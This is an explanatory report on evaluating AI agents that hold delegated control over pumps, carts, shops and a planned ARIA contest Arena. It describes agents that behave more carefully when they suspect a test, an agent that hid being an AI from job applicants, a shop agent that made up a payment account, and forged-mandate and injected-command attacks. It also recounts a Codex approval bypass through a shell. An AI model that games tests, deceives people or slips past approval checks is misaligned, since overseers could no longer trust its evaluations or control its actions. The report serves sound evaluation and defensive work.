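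By the rule of three, a retest would need about 300 varied closures without an error to show that a Waymo car enters fewer than 1% of closures by mistake. On public roads this takes time and a safety driver. On a range, staff can move the cones, signs and parked trucks between runs and test many layouts in a week, but they can build only the layouts they think of. A sensible plan would use both, with the range covering the layouts that caused earlier failures and the road supplying ones nobody expected.

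Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the total mileage. Some of the 270 million miles were driven by software that no longer runs on any car. A range certificate has the same problem, so it should name the exact version the operator tested and lapse, at least in part, when the developer updates the system.

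### When the agent knows it is a test

An AI agent might behave differently on a test track than on a road if it can tell them apart, whereas a brake works the same way on both. In safety evaluations, leading AI models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested.

A leading model may detect that it is being tested, though this won't necessarily change its behavior. If the farmer's agent were more careful when it detected a test, it would look safer on the range than on the farm.

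More runs wouldn't help, because the agent would be equally careful in all of them. Importance sampling could make matters worse, because it fills a test with emergencies. An agent that remembers earlier runs, or sees several emergencies in one night, could suspect that somebody is staging them. The weights correct for how often an event happens, but they assume the agent responds to each event as it would on the farm, so they can't correct for an agent that has become suspicious.

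A cyber-physical range has some advantages here over a text-based test, because real water and real sensor noise are harder to fake than a conversation. But a device named "testbed_pump_2", a clock that resets to midnight before every run, or moisture readings that are too smooth can still reveal the test to the agent. Before a test, the operator could show the agent's inputs to another AI model, ask whether they come from a test, and remove any details that reveal it.

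The operator can also run each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with every sign the operator can find removed. If the agent respects its water limit only in the obvious version, its good behaviour there doesn't count as evidence. If it respects the limit in both, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, since the agent may have recognised both as tests. If the farmer agrees, the operator could also forge moisture readings on the farm itself on a few nights out of hundreds, with an independent cut-off on the valves.

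## Testing delegated control: authority, handover and withdrawal

Even if the logs are genuine and the agent doesn't suspect a test, the operator must still decide what counts as a pass. For an agent with delegated control, the starting point is its mandate, because a range can test each clause with a scenario and a numerical measure.

### From clauses to measures

The irrigation agent's mandate allows it to use pumps one to three and 20 cubic metres of water until six in the morning. If the farmer adds a duty to call when something looks wrong, an operator could test how the agent carries out that duty.

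| Clause | Scenario | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A hot night with one blocked pipe | Share of the field at the right moisture by six, on the operator's own probes |
| Permitted actions | Pump two fails while pump four stands idle | Commands sent to pump four, including blocked ones |
| Limits | Forged readings of bone-dry soil | Cubic metres drawn above 20 |
| Duration | Watering that would take until 6:20 to finish | Minutes of pumping after six |
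| Duty to report | Two neighbouring probes that disagree widely | Missed calls and needless calls |
| Withdrawal | A stop command at a random moment | Seconds and litres until the water stops |

Each scenario gives the agent a reason to break the clause. Leaving pump four alone while the other three work doesn't show that the agent would still do so if it had a reason to use that pump.

Task success and breaches need separate scores, because an agent that does nothing all night never breaks a limit. In a combined score, a few nights of perfect soil could offset a flood.

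Calls for help also need two counts, one of missed calls and one of needless calls. Suppose the operator runs 100 test nights and sets up 20 of them so that only the farmer can make the right decision. If the agent calls on 15 of those nights and on 16 of the other 80, it has missed a quarter of the calls it should have made, and more than half of its 31 calls were needless. A farmer woken 16 times for nothing may stop answering. The operator also has to choose the 20 nights beforehand, or the grading will depend on hindsight.

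### Time to stop

Suppose an agent is driving a warehouse cart at 2 metres per second when its supervisor withdraws control by ordering a stop. The order takes half a second to reach the brakes, and the cart covers 1 metre in that time. It then brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops after another second and another metre. The cart travels 2 metres in the 1.5 seconds between the order and the stop.

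The stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the braking rate. Small changes in the conditions can have a large effect on this distance.

| Conditions | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, 0.5 s delay, 2 m/s² braking | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| Same, on a slippery floor (1 m/s² braking) | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
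| Same as the first, at 4 m/s | 2 m | 4 m | 6 m |
| Same as the first, with a 3 s delay | 6 m | 1 m | 7 m |

If a cart's stop command has to go through a language model, a three-second delay is plausible, so the command should have its own route to the brakes. The operator can still send the agent an ordinary message withdrawing its mandate, to test whether it obeys or finishes stacking the shelf first. These are separate tests because the brakes may work well even if the agent ignores the operator.

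A stop order can also get lost. One remedy is to give the cart a permission that expires unless the supervisor's computer keeps renewing it. If the cart brakes whenever a second passes without a renewal, it travels at most 3 metres after the link fails. TACE, the backup controller for military test aircraft, also responds to a lost link without waiting for an order.

The operator should send the stop command at random moments, including awkward ones such as when the cart is halfway up a ramp, and report the longest stopping time as well as the average. If 300 stops all take under two seconds, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% would take longer under the same conditions.

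### Handing control to a person

A cart can stop and wait, but a car on a motorway may need to hand control to a driver who may be reading email. Takeover time is the delay from the car's takeover request, or from the event that calls for action, until the driver resumes control by braking, steering or pressing a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a person sat in a driving simulator, often doing another task, while the automation drove until an alarm sounded or a hazard appeared. Only five of the experiments used real cars.

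The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their mean was 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how much time people think they have. The table shows how the average changed between two versions of the same experiment.

| Change in conditions | Change in takeover time |
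|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| A device in the driver's hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound, compared with only a visual alert | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Results also differ between reviews. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later review of 51 studies, reports that requests are associated with a 64.7% shorter takeover time, a much larger effect than 0.58 seconds, and that heavier traffic is associated with quicker takeovers. An operator should measure takeover time with its own machine and alarm instead of using a published figure.

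If a range operator tests the same ten volunteers all day, they will respond a second faster than they did at first. A farmer whose agent hands over control once a year never gets that practice. Only a volunteer's first handover is realistic, so the operator needs many volunteers.

Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and finds that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it lists, young drivers in moderate traffic took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, as reaction times often do, about four in ten drivers need longer than the average, one in 20 needs more than six seconds, and one in 100 needs more than eight.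 At 130 km/h, a car covers 289 metres in eight seconds.

A very early warning can also fail, because drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need to take over in the current situation and add a margin. They don't say how large the margin should be, and if the car underestimates how long a sleepy driver needs, it will give too little time to the person who needs it most.

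Evidence from real roads suggests that these experiments stop timing too soon. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 unstaged takeovers by 364 drivers. The cars had driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 takeovers.

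In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

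The study shows that danger can peak after the person takes control, so a range should keep measuring until the gap to the car ahead is growing again. It doesn't prove that the handover made things worse, because it had no matching group who drove by hand throughout, and any driver braking for a slower car keeps getting closer until their speeds match.

In the recordings, the driver acted before the assistance disengaged in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, so both were briefly in control. The moment of handover therefore needs a definition, and a mandate should specify whose command takes priority during the overlap.

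### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and do all the driving while switched on. According to the text on MarkLines, an automotive information service, the driver must be able to override the system at any time. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must switch off any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else. If the driver doesn't respond properly, the car must be able to stop by itself.

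The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. In ordinary cases the driver gets at least ten seconds before the car begins its own emergency manoeuvre. On the lognormal curve above, only about one driver in 500 would need longer, but the curve is based on alert volunteers. The automatic stop is for drivers who do not take over in time.

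A broader regulation, number 185, would cover automated driving systems in general. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a parallel global regulation will require each country to act through its own regulatory process.

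These newer rules give a range fewer ready-made tests. At a UN meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its written safety argument and monitoring after sale than on fixed test methods with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the record. A manufacturer could use takeover results from a range in its safety argument, but it would have to justify its own threshold.

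The engineering body SAE proposed wording in April 2026 under which having a person ready to take over would not excuse a weaker automatic stop. Systems with and without a human fallback would both have to aim to stop in a safe and legal place once they leave the conditions they were designed for, according to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

A range can apply the same principle to the farmer's agent. In half of the reporting scenarios, nobody answers the phone, and the range operator records whether the agent closes the valves, carries on or tries an unauthorised fix.

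Responsibility has to be as clear as control. If a person takes control two seconds before a crash, it is hard to argue that they caused it. Under the UN's separate rules for driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible. For automated driving, FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, also warns against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise.

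### Should a person delegate at all?

Two American programmes went beyond limits and handovers and studied when people would or should give a machine authority in the first place.

DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, studied delegation to algorithms in medical triage. When there are more casualties than medics, good doctors may disagree about whom to treat first, so there is no agreed correct answer for scoring an algorithm. The programme aimed to measure the values behind a trusted person's decisions, adjust an algorithm to match them, and then test whether people would let it decide.

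A team led by Kitware, one of the contractors, published work on the adjusting step in 2024. It built 62 triage scenarios around six attributes, such as fairness and how much a patient's blame for an injury should count. The team could use instructions alone to steer open language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, towards a chosen attribute. This was a written exercise with models that are now old, and it didn't test whether medics would delegate to them.

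Willingness to delegate is also an imperfect measure, because a medic may trust an algorithm that shares their values even when it misjudges a wound. A range could check this by using mannequins whose injuries the operator has chosen and comparing how often medics delegate with how often the algorithm is right.

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that different software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, a DARPA programme flew it 21 times with controllers trained by machine learning, and changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, at distances down to about 600 metres, though DARPA didn't say which aircraft won. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

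Even if no pilot had needed to step in on any of the 21 flights, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 13% per flight. The actual results are harder to interpret because the software kept changing, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system. The programme did show that learned controllers could fly close to another aircraft within safety rules while engineers revised the code between flights.

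In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A for about an hour. He told the Associated Press afterwards that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. One smooth flight without live weapons provides very little evidence of how the software would make that decision, but it was apparently enough to persuade him.

The Air Force has since moved on to aircraft with nobody on board to take over. The first two prototypes of its drone wingmen flew in August and October 2025. A person can withdraw control from them only through a radio link.

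### Authority passed down a chain

An agent with a mandate may hand part of the job to other agents. Suppose the irrigation agent finds a fault and calls in a repair agent from the pump's manufacturer. The farmer has never heard of the repair agent and gave it no mandate.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a way to keep authority from growing as agents delegate to one another. Each agent has a list of resources it may use, actions it may take, data it may see and combinations of actions it must not perform. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both agents calculates the second agent's new limits. The second agent may use only the resources, actions and data that appear on both lists, and it must not perform any combination of actions forbidden by either list.

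For example, the irrigation agent may read, open and close pumps one to three. The repair agent may normally read, open and reconfigure pumps two to five, but when the irrigation agent calls it in, it can only read and open pumps two and three. It also inherits the running totals, so if the irrigation agent has used 14 cubic metres, the repair agent has at most six left. The repair agent can't reconfigure the faulty pump, so it has to ask the farmer for permission.

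Every request goes through a gateway, which makes six checks:

1. **Identity.** The agent making the request belongs to this chain.
2. **Scope.** The action is within its limits and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
3. **Context.** The request belongs to this task and not to an earlier one.
4. **Approval.** A high-impact action carries a single-use approval for exactly that action.
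5. **Evidence.** The log is working, so there will be a record.
6. **Purpose.** The action fits the purpose that the person declared at the start.

If any check fails, the gateway refuses the request. Muruaga proves that an agent further down the chain can never reach more than the one above it, as long as the gateway narrows the lists and carries the totals forward. No computer has checked the proof. The software gave the expected answer in all 99 test chains of two to eight links, allowing 23 requests and refusing 76.

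For a range, the most useful part of the study is its method of testing the gateway. A red team usually has to trick the agent before it can find out whether the limits hold. Muruaga instead inserted the attacker's command directly into the agent's stream of actions, right after its first legitimate one. An operator could do the same by sending "open pump four" in the agent's name.

The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Without the gateway, attempts to leak data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting, and with it none succeeded. The gateway also cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attempts to manipulate records from 90.5% to 12.1%.

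The protection also lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions and by 13.9 when nobody could. The tests covered only office tasks. Muruaga wrote the adaptive attacks himself, so an outside red team might attack more successfully.

The gateway also doesn't examine the details of an allowed action. On another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action got through. On a farm, opening a valve for ten minutes and for ten hours are the same type of action. A gate like the one in the trapped-ion laboratory, which compares each value with a limit, would catch the difference, so a physical system needs both checks. The gateway's memory covers only one session, so an agent could avoid a ban on both filling a tank and draining it over the seedlings by doing one on Monday and the other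 on Tuesday.

### Settings and real authority

The gateway only helps if every route to the pumps goes through it. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined how well the settings of real agent systems match what the agents can do. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords, and looked for the smallest group of human or AI participants that could bring about each one.

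They applied this to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The table shows six of them.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 1.00 |
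| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default with an AI reviewer | 552 | 2.84 |

"Full access" in Codex adds only two possible outcomes, but it lets the agent reach every outcome alone, compared with 53% before. OpenCode's plan mode stops the main agent from editing files in the normal way, but the agent can still edit them by running commands, so the restriction removes no outcomes. Gemini's plan mode removes the command line and cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

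Chen and colleagues also found a way around Codex's approval step for certain deletion commands. An agent could open a command shell, which the rules allowed, and type the deletion there. This worked inside the project folder, but a sandbox blocked deletions outside it however the agent sent the command. The team reported the problem privately to OpenAI in September 2026.

On a farm, software that refuses the command "start pump four" checks a request, while a padlock on the pump's power switch limits what any request can achieve. An operator should therefore test whether pump four can be made to run by any route, including the maintenance screen and the repair agent.

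Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. When Codex creates helper agents, each has the same authority as the original and can act alone. A farmer who withdraws control by stopping the main agent may therefore leave three helpers pumping, so the time to stop should be measured until the last agent has stopped.

A required reviewer adds a check in principle, but the method counts a reviewer who approves everything the same as a careful one, and Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission prompts. An operator could measure how carefully a reviewer checks requests by hiding a few dangerous ones among a hundred ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewer approves. The study also counts what is possible, not what is likely, and its results apply only to the versions it examined.

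### When the mandate is wrong

An agent can pass all of these tests and still do damage that the mandate allows. Suppose the farmer's field covers 4,000 square metres. Spread evenly, 20 cubic metres of water would cover it to a depth of 5 millimetres, about as much as falls on a rainy afternoon. Poured onto one bed of 100 square metres, the same water would be 200 millimetres deep and would drown the seedlings. The agent would have used the right pumps, stayed within the limit and stopped at six. The mistake was the farmer's, who set a limit for the whole field but none for each bed.

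In the chain study, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in one benchmark when its list of forbidden combinations was complete. After Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Elsewhere, 18 attacks got past the full set of checks. In 14 of them the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate task, and in the other four the list was missing a pair. Muruaga's proof that forbidden outcomes can't happen assumes that the list covers them all, and his measure of completeness compares the list only with the harms that the list's author thought of.

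The objection is right that obedience on a range is not evidence of a good mandate. But an operator can test the mandate itself by giving it to an agent built to do as much harm as it can while obeying every clause. With the farmer's mandate, such an agent would probably find the 100-square-metre bed on the first night. Because the agent breaks no rule, any damage it does is the fault of the mandate's wording. A physical range with real seedlings suits this test better than a simulation.

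The farmer can also judge the results without being told which clauses of the mandate the agent obeyed. If the farmer is unhappy with a night when the agent obeyed every clause, the mandate probably lacks one. If the agent broke a limit and the farmer is pleased, the limit may be too tight, or the agent may have been lucky.

Neither method will find a problem that nobody stages and the hostile agent doesn't discover. The duty to report helps a little, if the agent calls when its instructions seem to lead to a result the farmer wouldn't want. The farmer can also keep the first mandates short. A mandate that lapses after a week has to be rewritten, and the farmer can then use seven nights of real logs to do it.

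## AI agents that run shops and machines, and the Scaling Trust Arena

The farmer's agent controls only three pumps, but Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has put language models in charge of whole businesses and let them hire staff. ARIA has since picked the company to help build its Arena, a planned set of small businesses that trade with one another while under attack.

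According to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, the company's main customers are AI laboratories that want to know how well their models work on their own. Some of its tests are simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated business for a year, negotiates with suppliers and deals with disruptions, and its score depends on its final bank balance. The score doesn't account for how the model earned the money, so a model that lied to a supplier to get a discount would score higher if the lie worked.

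### A robot and two vending machines

Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, tests how well a language model can direct a household robot. The model uses camera images to choose where the robot goes, and simpler software controls the wheels. One task is to work out which delivered package contains the butter and take it to the person who asked for it. The best models scored 40%, while people given the same tasks averaged 95%. The models did worst at planning multi-step movements and at social details, such as waiting until the person had taken the butter. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

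In the same year, Anthropic's Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude could search for products, set prices and message customers, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money. When customers asked for tungsten cubes, Claude bought a batch and sold them at a loss. It also let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

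The two companies later put a similar machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent ordered stock, set prices and was supposed to make a profit, but users quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). The Journal reported that the agent gave away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, and ended more than $1,000 in debt. One reporter sent it forged board minutes suspending all profit-making.

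The forged minutes were an attack on the mandate. Somebody could also attack the farmer's mandate by sending the irrigation agent a forged message that raises the limit from 20 cubic metres to 200. A range can test this by sending both forged and genuine changes and counting separately how many forgeries the agent accepts and how many genuine changes it rejects, because an agent that rejects every message would also ignore the farmer's real order to stop.

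### The San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café

In 2026 Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and handed it to an agent called Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it", according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna commissioned a mural, and it handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants serve customers and fill the shelves, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes.

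Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The company has therefore kept part of the authority, and the workers still get their wages after a bad month of sales.

The agent's choice of stock is odd. The New York Times, quoted by RetailOwner, found four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, along with empty front windows and no sign outside. A more serious failure was that Luna did not tell some job applicants it was an AI when it judged that this would make them less likely to take the job, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

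The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona manages almost everything except making and serving the coffee. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. Those sales average under $300 a day, out of which the café has to pay for ingredients, rent and wages.

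Mona's ordering was worse than its sales. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas now display its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

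### Why the café is weaker evidence than a range

These results don't establish whether Mona is a bad manager, because new cafés often lose money in their first weeks and some of this one's customers surely came to see the AI. Andon Labs could have compared Mona with a human manager who had the same budget and a similar site, or switched managers every few weeks in the same café. With switching, though, a person who took over in the fourth week would start with Mona's leftover stock, including the tomatoes, whereas every run on a range can begin with the same stock.

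The staff's corrections also keep some of the agent's mistakes out of the accounts. In a hypothetical season of 200 orders, 12 are absurd and the baristas stop nine of them before any money is spent. The accounts would show three bad orders, or 1.5%, but the agent's real error rate would be 6%. A range would log each order as the agent placed it, just as it should log commands that a safety filter blocks.

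The Hall of Shame can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because it leaves out the sensible orders. Nobody kept a systematic record of attacks. The reporters' successes in the newsroom made a good story, but judging the agent would also require a record of their failed attempts. In the café, perhaps no one has tried to cheat Mona.

Field trials are good at finding failures that nobody would think to test for. An engineer writing test scenarios probably wouldn't think of an agent ordering eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Once the mistake is known, a range can recreate the conditions that led to it. The operator could give the agent equipment lists for 100 kitchens, each with one appliance missing, and count the orders that need the missing appliance to see whether the agent makes this mistake regularly.

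A range could also test Luna's phone calls. Hundreds of actors could apply for an invented job, and researchers could count how often the agent admits to being an AI. Unlike the real applicants, the actors would have agreed to be part of an experiment.

### What ARIA plans to build

The Arena would combine real trade with a site that the organisers control. ARIA describes a physical space in the UK where AI agents run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will act as red teams and earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses.

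For example, one agent might sell plastic hooks that it makes on a 3D printer. It would buy plastic from a second agent, pay through a third and promise delivery by noon. A red team could sell the first agent the wrong plastic, forge a delivery notice, or pose as a customer and ask for other customers' addresses.

Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building the Arena. BT6 is a group of hackers known for breaking AI models' safeguards, and Amodo Design is a British engineering company. ARIA asked in February 2026 whether it should partner with existing ranges, but none of the three runs one. Amodo could presumably build the machines, but the Arena's operators will have to learn for themselves much of what the staff of iTrust and the Robotarium already know about letting strangers run hardware.

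Most of the terms come from ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), a tender from March. It offered about £10 million over three years, a fifth of the programme's budget, for one partner to design, build and run the Arena with ARIA. The first contract would last a year, and ARIA could extend it. The partner needed a UK base or a plan to set one up.

ARIA kept control of the programme's governance and the choice of challenges. The partner would build and run the challenges and maintain the platform, and ARIA might bring in outside designers to write the attack scenarios. This split helps with a problem RoboChallenge met, where the people running a test could choose conditions that suited one entrant. It helps less than it could, because the partner will have to advise on which challenges are practical.

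The tender describes two kinds of test. A benchmark measures one skill, and anyone can download it and run it locally. A challenge is a live session between several agents, each with a task and a set of security policies. ARIA may run the same challenge several times for a statistically meaningful result.

ARIA tentatively planned to set aside £250,000 a quarter for prizes, split among the active challenges, and £1 million for the winner of each "season". If a season lasts a year, that makes £2 million a year.

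### What changed after the tender

ARIA's first thesis, from November 2025, planned a series of challenges. By March the plan had changed to a permanent platform that would start online. The tender suggested adding simulations next, then robots and trusted sensors where they would make the tests better or more realistic. Since then the plan has become more ambitious, and its schedule has moved later.

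| | Tender, March 2026 | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Public test version July to September, launch in October 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Starting point | A digital Arena, with hardware later | A physical space |
| Builder | One partner | Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design |
| Agents' work | Separate challenges, with running a business as one example | Running organisations in a shared economy |

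ARIA has released an initial specification and is taking comments on Discord, so the rules may change again. The specification now describes only the physical space, so it is unclear whether a digital stage will still come first. A digital stage would be worth keeping, because a flaw in the payment system is much cheaper to find before the printers and stock are in place. The Arena has produced no results yet.

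The tender also gave examples other than running a business. In one, an automated laboratory has to teach a new method to a competitor it doesn't trust. In another, teams of robots map a disaster site while some of them share false information. A robot might also have to prove that it performed a physical action, in a way a stranger could check. Such proof would be useful to the hook seller's customers, since a chip can attest to the software but can't confirm that the printer ran. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a Cambridge team that is working on part of this problem by hiding watermarks in robots' movements.

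The best-specified example concerns private data. Agents earn points for finding what their data have in common and lose points if any agent learns more than that. Two workshops, for instance, might each keep a list of suppliers that sent them faulty parts, and want to know which names are on both lists without revealing the rest. Cryptographers have a method for this:

1. **Convert.** Both agents turn each name into a large number x, using the same public recipe.
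2. **Lock.** The first agent raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the second raises its numbers to a secret power b. They use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work backwards, and they exchange the results.
3. **Lock again.** Each agent raises the numbers it received to its own secret power and shares the results.
4. **Match.** A name on both lists now gives the same number, x^(ab), whichever agent went first. The other names look like random numbers.

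An agent can cheat without breaking the cryptography by putting every supplier in the country on its own list, which lets it learn the other workshop's whole list. A limit on list length would help. ARIA would not tell the agents about the cryptographic method, because the challenge is meant to test whether they discover for themselves that cryptography is useful.

### Scoring usefulness and security together

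ARIA wants to score agents on utility, which is how well they complete their tasks, and security, which is how well they follow their policies. Contestants need separate scores for the same reason the farmer's agent does. Three invented agents, each run for 100 sessions, show how the two scores work together.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Sessions without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 0 | 100 |
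| Eager | 90 | 70 |
| Careful | 70 | 96 |

The refuser would rank first on security alone because it turns down every request. The eager agent would rank first on utility alone, even though it leaks data in 30 sessions, more than any other agent. Averaging the two scores would still give the refuser 50 out of 100.

None of these three agents beats another on both measures. A fourth agent that completed 60 tasks with 90 clean sessions would do worse than the careful one on both, so nobody would have a reason to choose it. Plotting one measure against the other therefore makes it possible to rule out some agents without deciding how much security is worth.

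Choosing between the eager and careful agents requires putting a price on completed tasks and breaches. If a completed task earns £10 and a breach costs £L, the eager agent makes £(900 − 30L) and the careful one makes £(700 − 4L). The eager agent is the better choice when a breach costs less than about £7.70, for example if a typical breach reveals the shop's opening hours. Above that the careful agent is better, for example if a typical breach reveals customers' bank details.

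ARIA suggests that security can ultimately be counted as part of usefulness, because an insecure agent is less useful over a long enough time. This works only if the organisation is harmed by its own breaches. When the hook seller leaks addresses, most of the harm falls on its customers, and the season may end before anyone complains. A contest that ranked organisations by profit alone could therefore reward leaking, so ARIA is right to score security and usefulness separately.

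The separate totals for finished tasks and breaches don't show how many tasks each agent finished without a breach. The eager agent finished 90 tasks and had 30 breaches, so it finished between 60 and 70 without a breach, depending on how many of the breaches happened in finished tasks. For the careful agent, the range is 66 to 70. By this count, the eager agent's lead shrinks from 20 tasks to four at most, and it may be behind. The Arena should publish this count as well.

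Security scores will also depend on who is attacking. If a contestant's breaches rise from four per 100 sessions in spring to ten in summer, either the agent got worse or the red teams got better. ARIA plans to enter a baseline agent of its own, which could show which of these happened if ARIA leaves it unchanged. If the baseline's breaches rise from 20 to 50 over the same months, also a 2.5-fold increase, the red teams have improved and the contestant is probably as secure as it was. ARIA also plans a baseline red team, which could show whether the agents have improved against a fixed set of attacks.

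ARIA also plans to measure what each task costs and how well an agent copes with different challenges.

### Attacks on the Arena itself

Some contestants may find it easier to attack the scoring system than to run a good shop. ARIA listed four threats to the platform and asked applicants to propose defences.

- **Escaping the sandbox.** An agent that breaks out of the compartment it runs in might reach the software that records sales, and edit its own results.
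- **Fake identities.** One team could enter the same agent under ten names. If luck typically moves a score by five points either way, the best of ten identical copies will finish nearly eight points above its true level on average.
- **Theft.** A team could steal a rival's code or strategy.
- **Overload.** A flood of requests could stop the payment service. In a physical Arena, this could also leave a rival's goods unsold or its printer idle.

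The rules need to separate these attacks from the ones that earn prizes. A red team that tricks the hook seller into revealing an address has found a weakness in an agent, while one that jams the site's Wi-Fi stops everyone's business, learns little about any agent, and might hurt someone in a building with moving machines. The tender raised the idea of legal protection for the partner against what contestants do within a challenge, but warned that this might not be possible.

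The tender also creates a problem by specifying that the Arena will not host agents. If teams run them on their own computers, the organisers, like RoboChallenge, may be unable to tell what is sending the commands. A person could secretly run the "autonomous" shop, and a £1 million prize gives teams a good reason to try. ARIA could require attestation, at least from the winners.

ARIA also says it won't guarantee fairness in computing power. In its thesis, it promises credits, hardware kits and grants for smaller teams, and some challenges may reward cheap agents. A rich team could still try thousands of strategies privately before entering one.

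### Can ARIA be neutral?

In its thesis, ARIA argues that the Arena can be neutral ground, and that no single AI laboratory or for-profit organisation could run a neutral arena. The claim that the Arena can be neutral is plausible, because ARIA has no model to sell, whereas a laboratory that ran the contest would be grading its own models. ARIA wants anyone in the world to be able to take part, and plans to release results after 60 days by default, with delays for dangerous vulnerabilities.

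Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* was an open contest on the company's platform with $171,800 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for it. The models were anonymous, and experts from the British and American government AI safety institutes did the judging. The contest didn't involve an economy or machines, but it suggests that a company can host a fair contest if others do the judging.

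ARIA has handed much of the running of the Arena to companies. One of them, Andon Labs, gets most of its revenue from the laboratories whose models are likely to power many of the contestants. ARIA will choose the challenges, enter its own baseline agent and red team, and pay for some of the competing tools and agents. None of this makes cheating likely, but an outsider who loses to an ARIA-funded team will want to see the transcripts, which ARIA has promised to release only "at some point".

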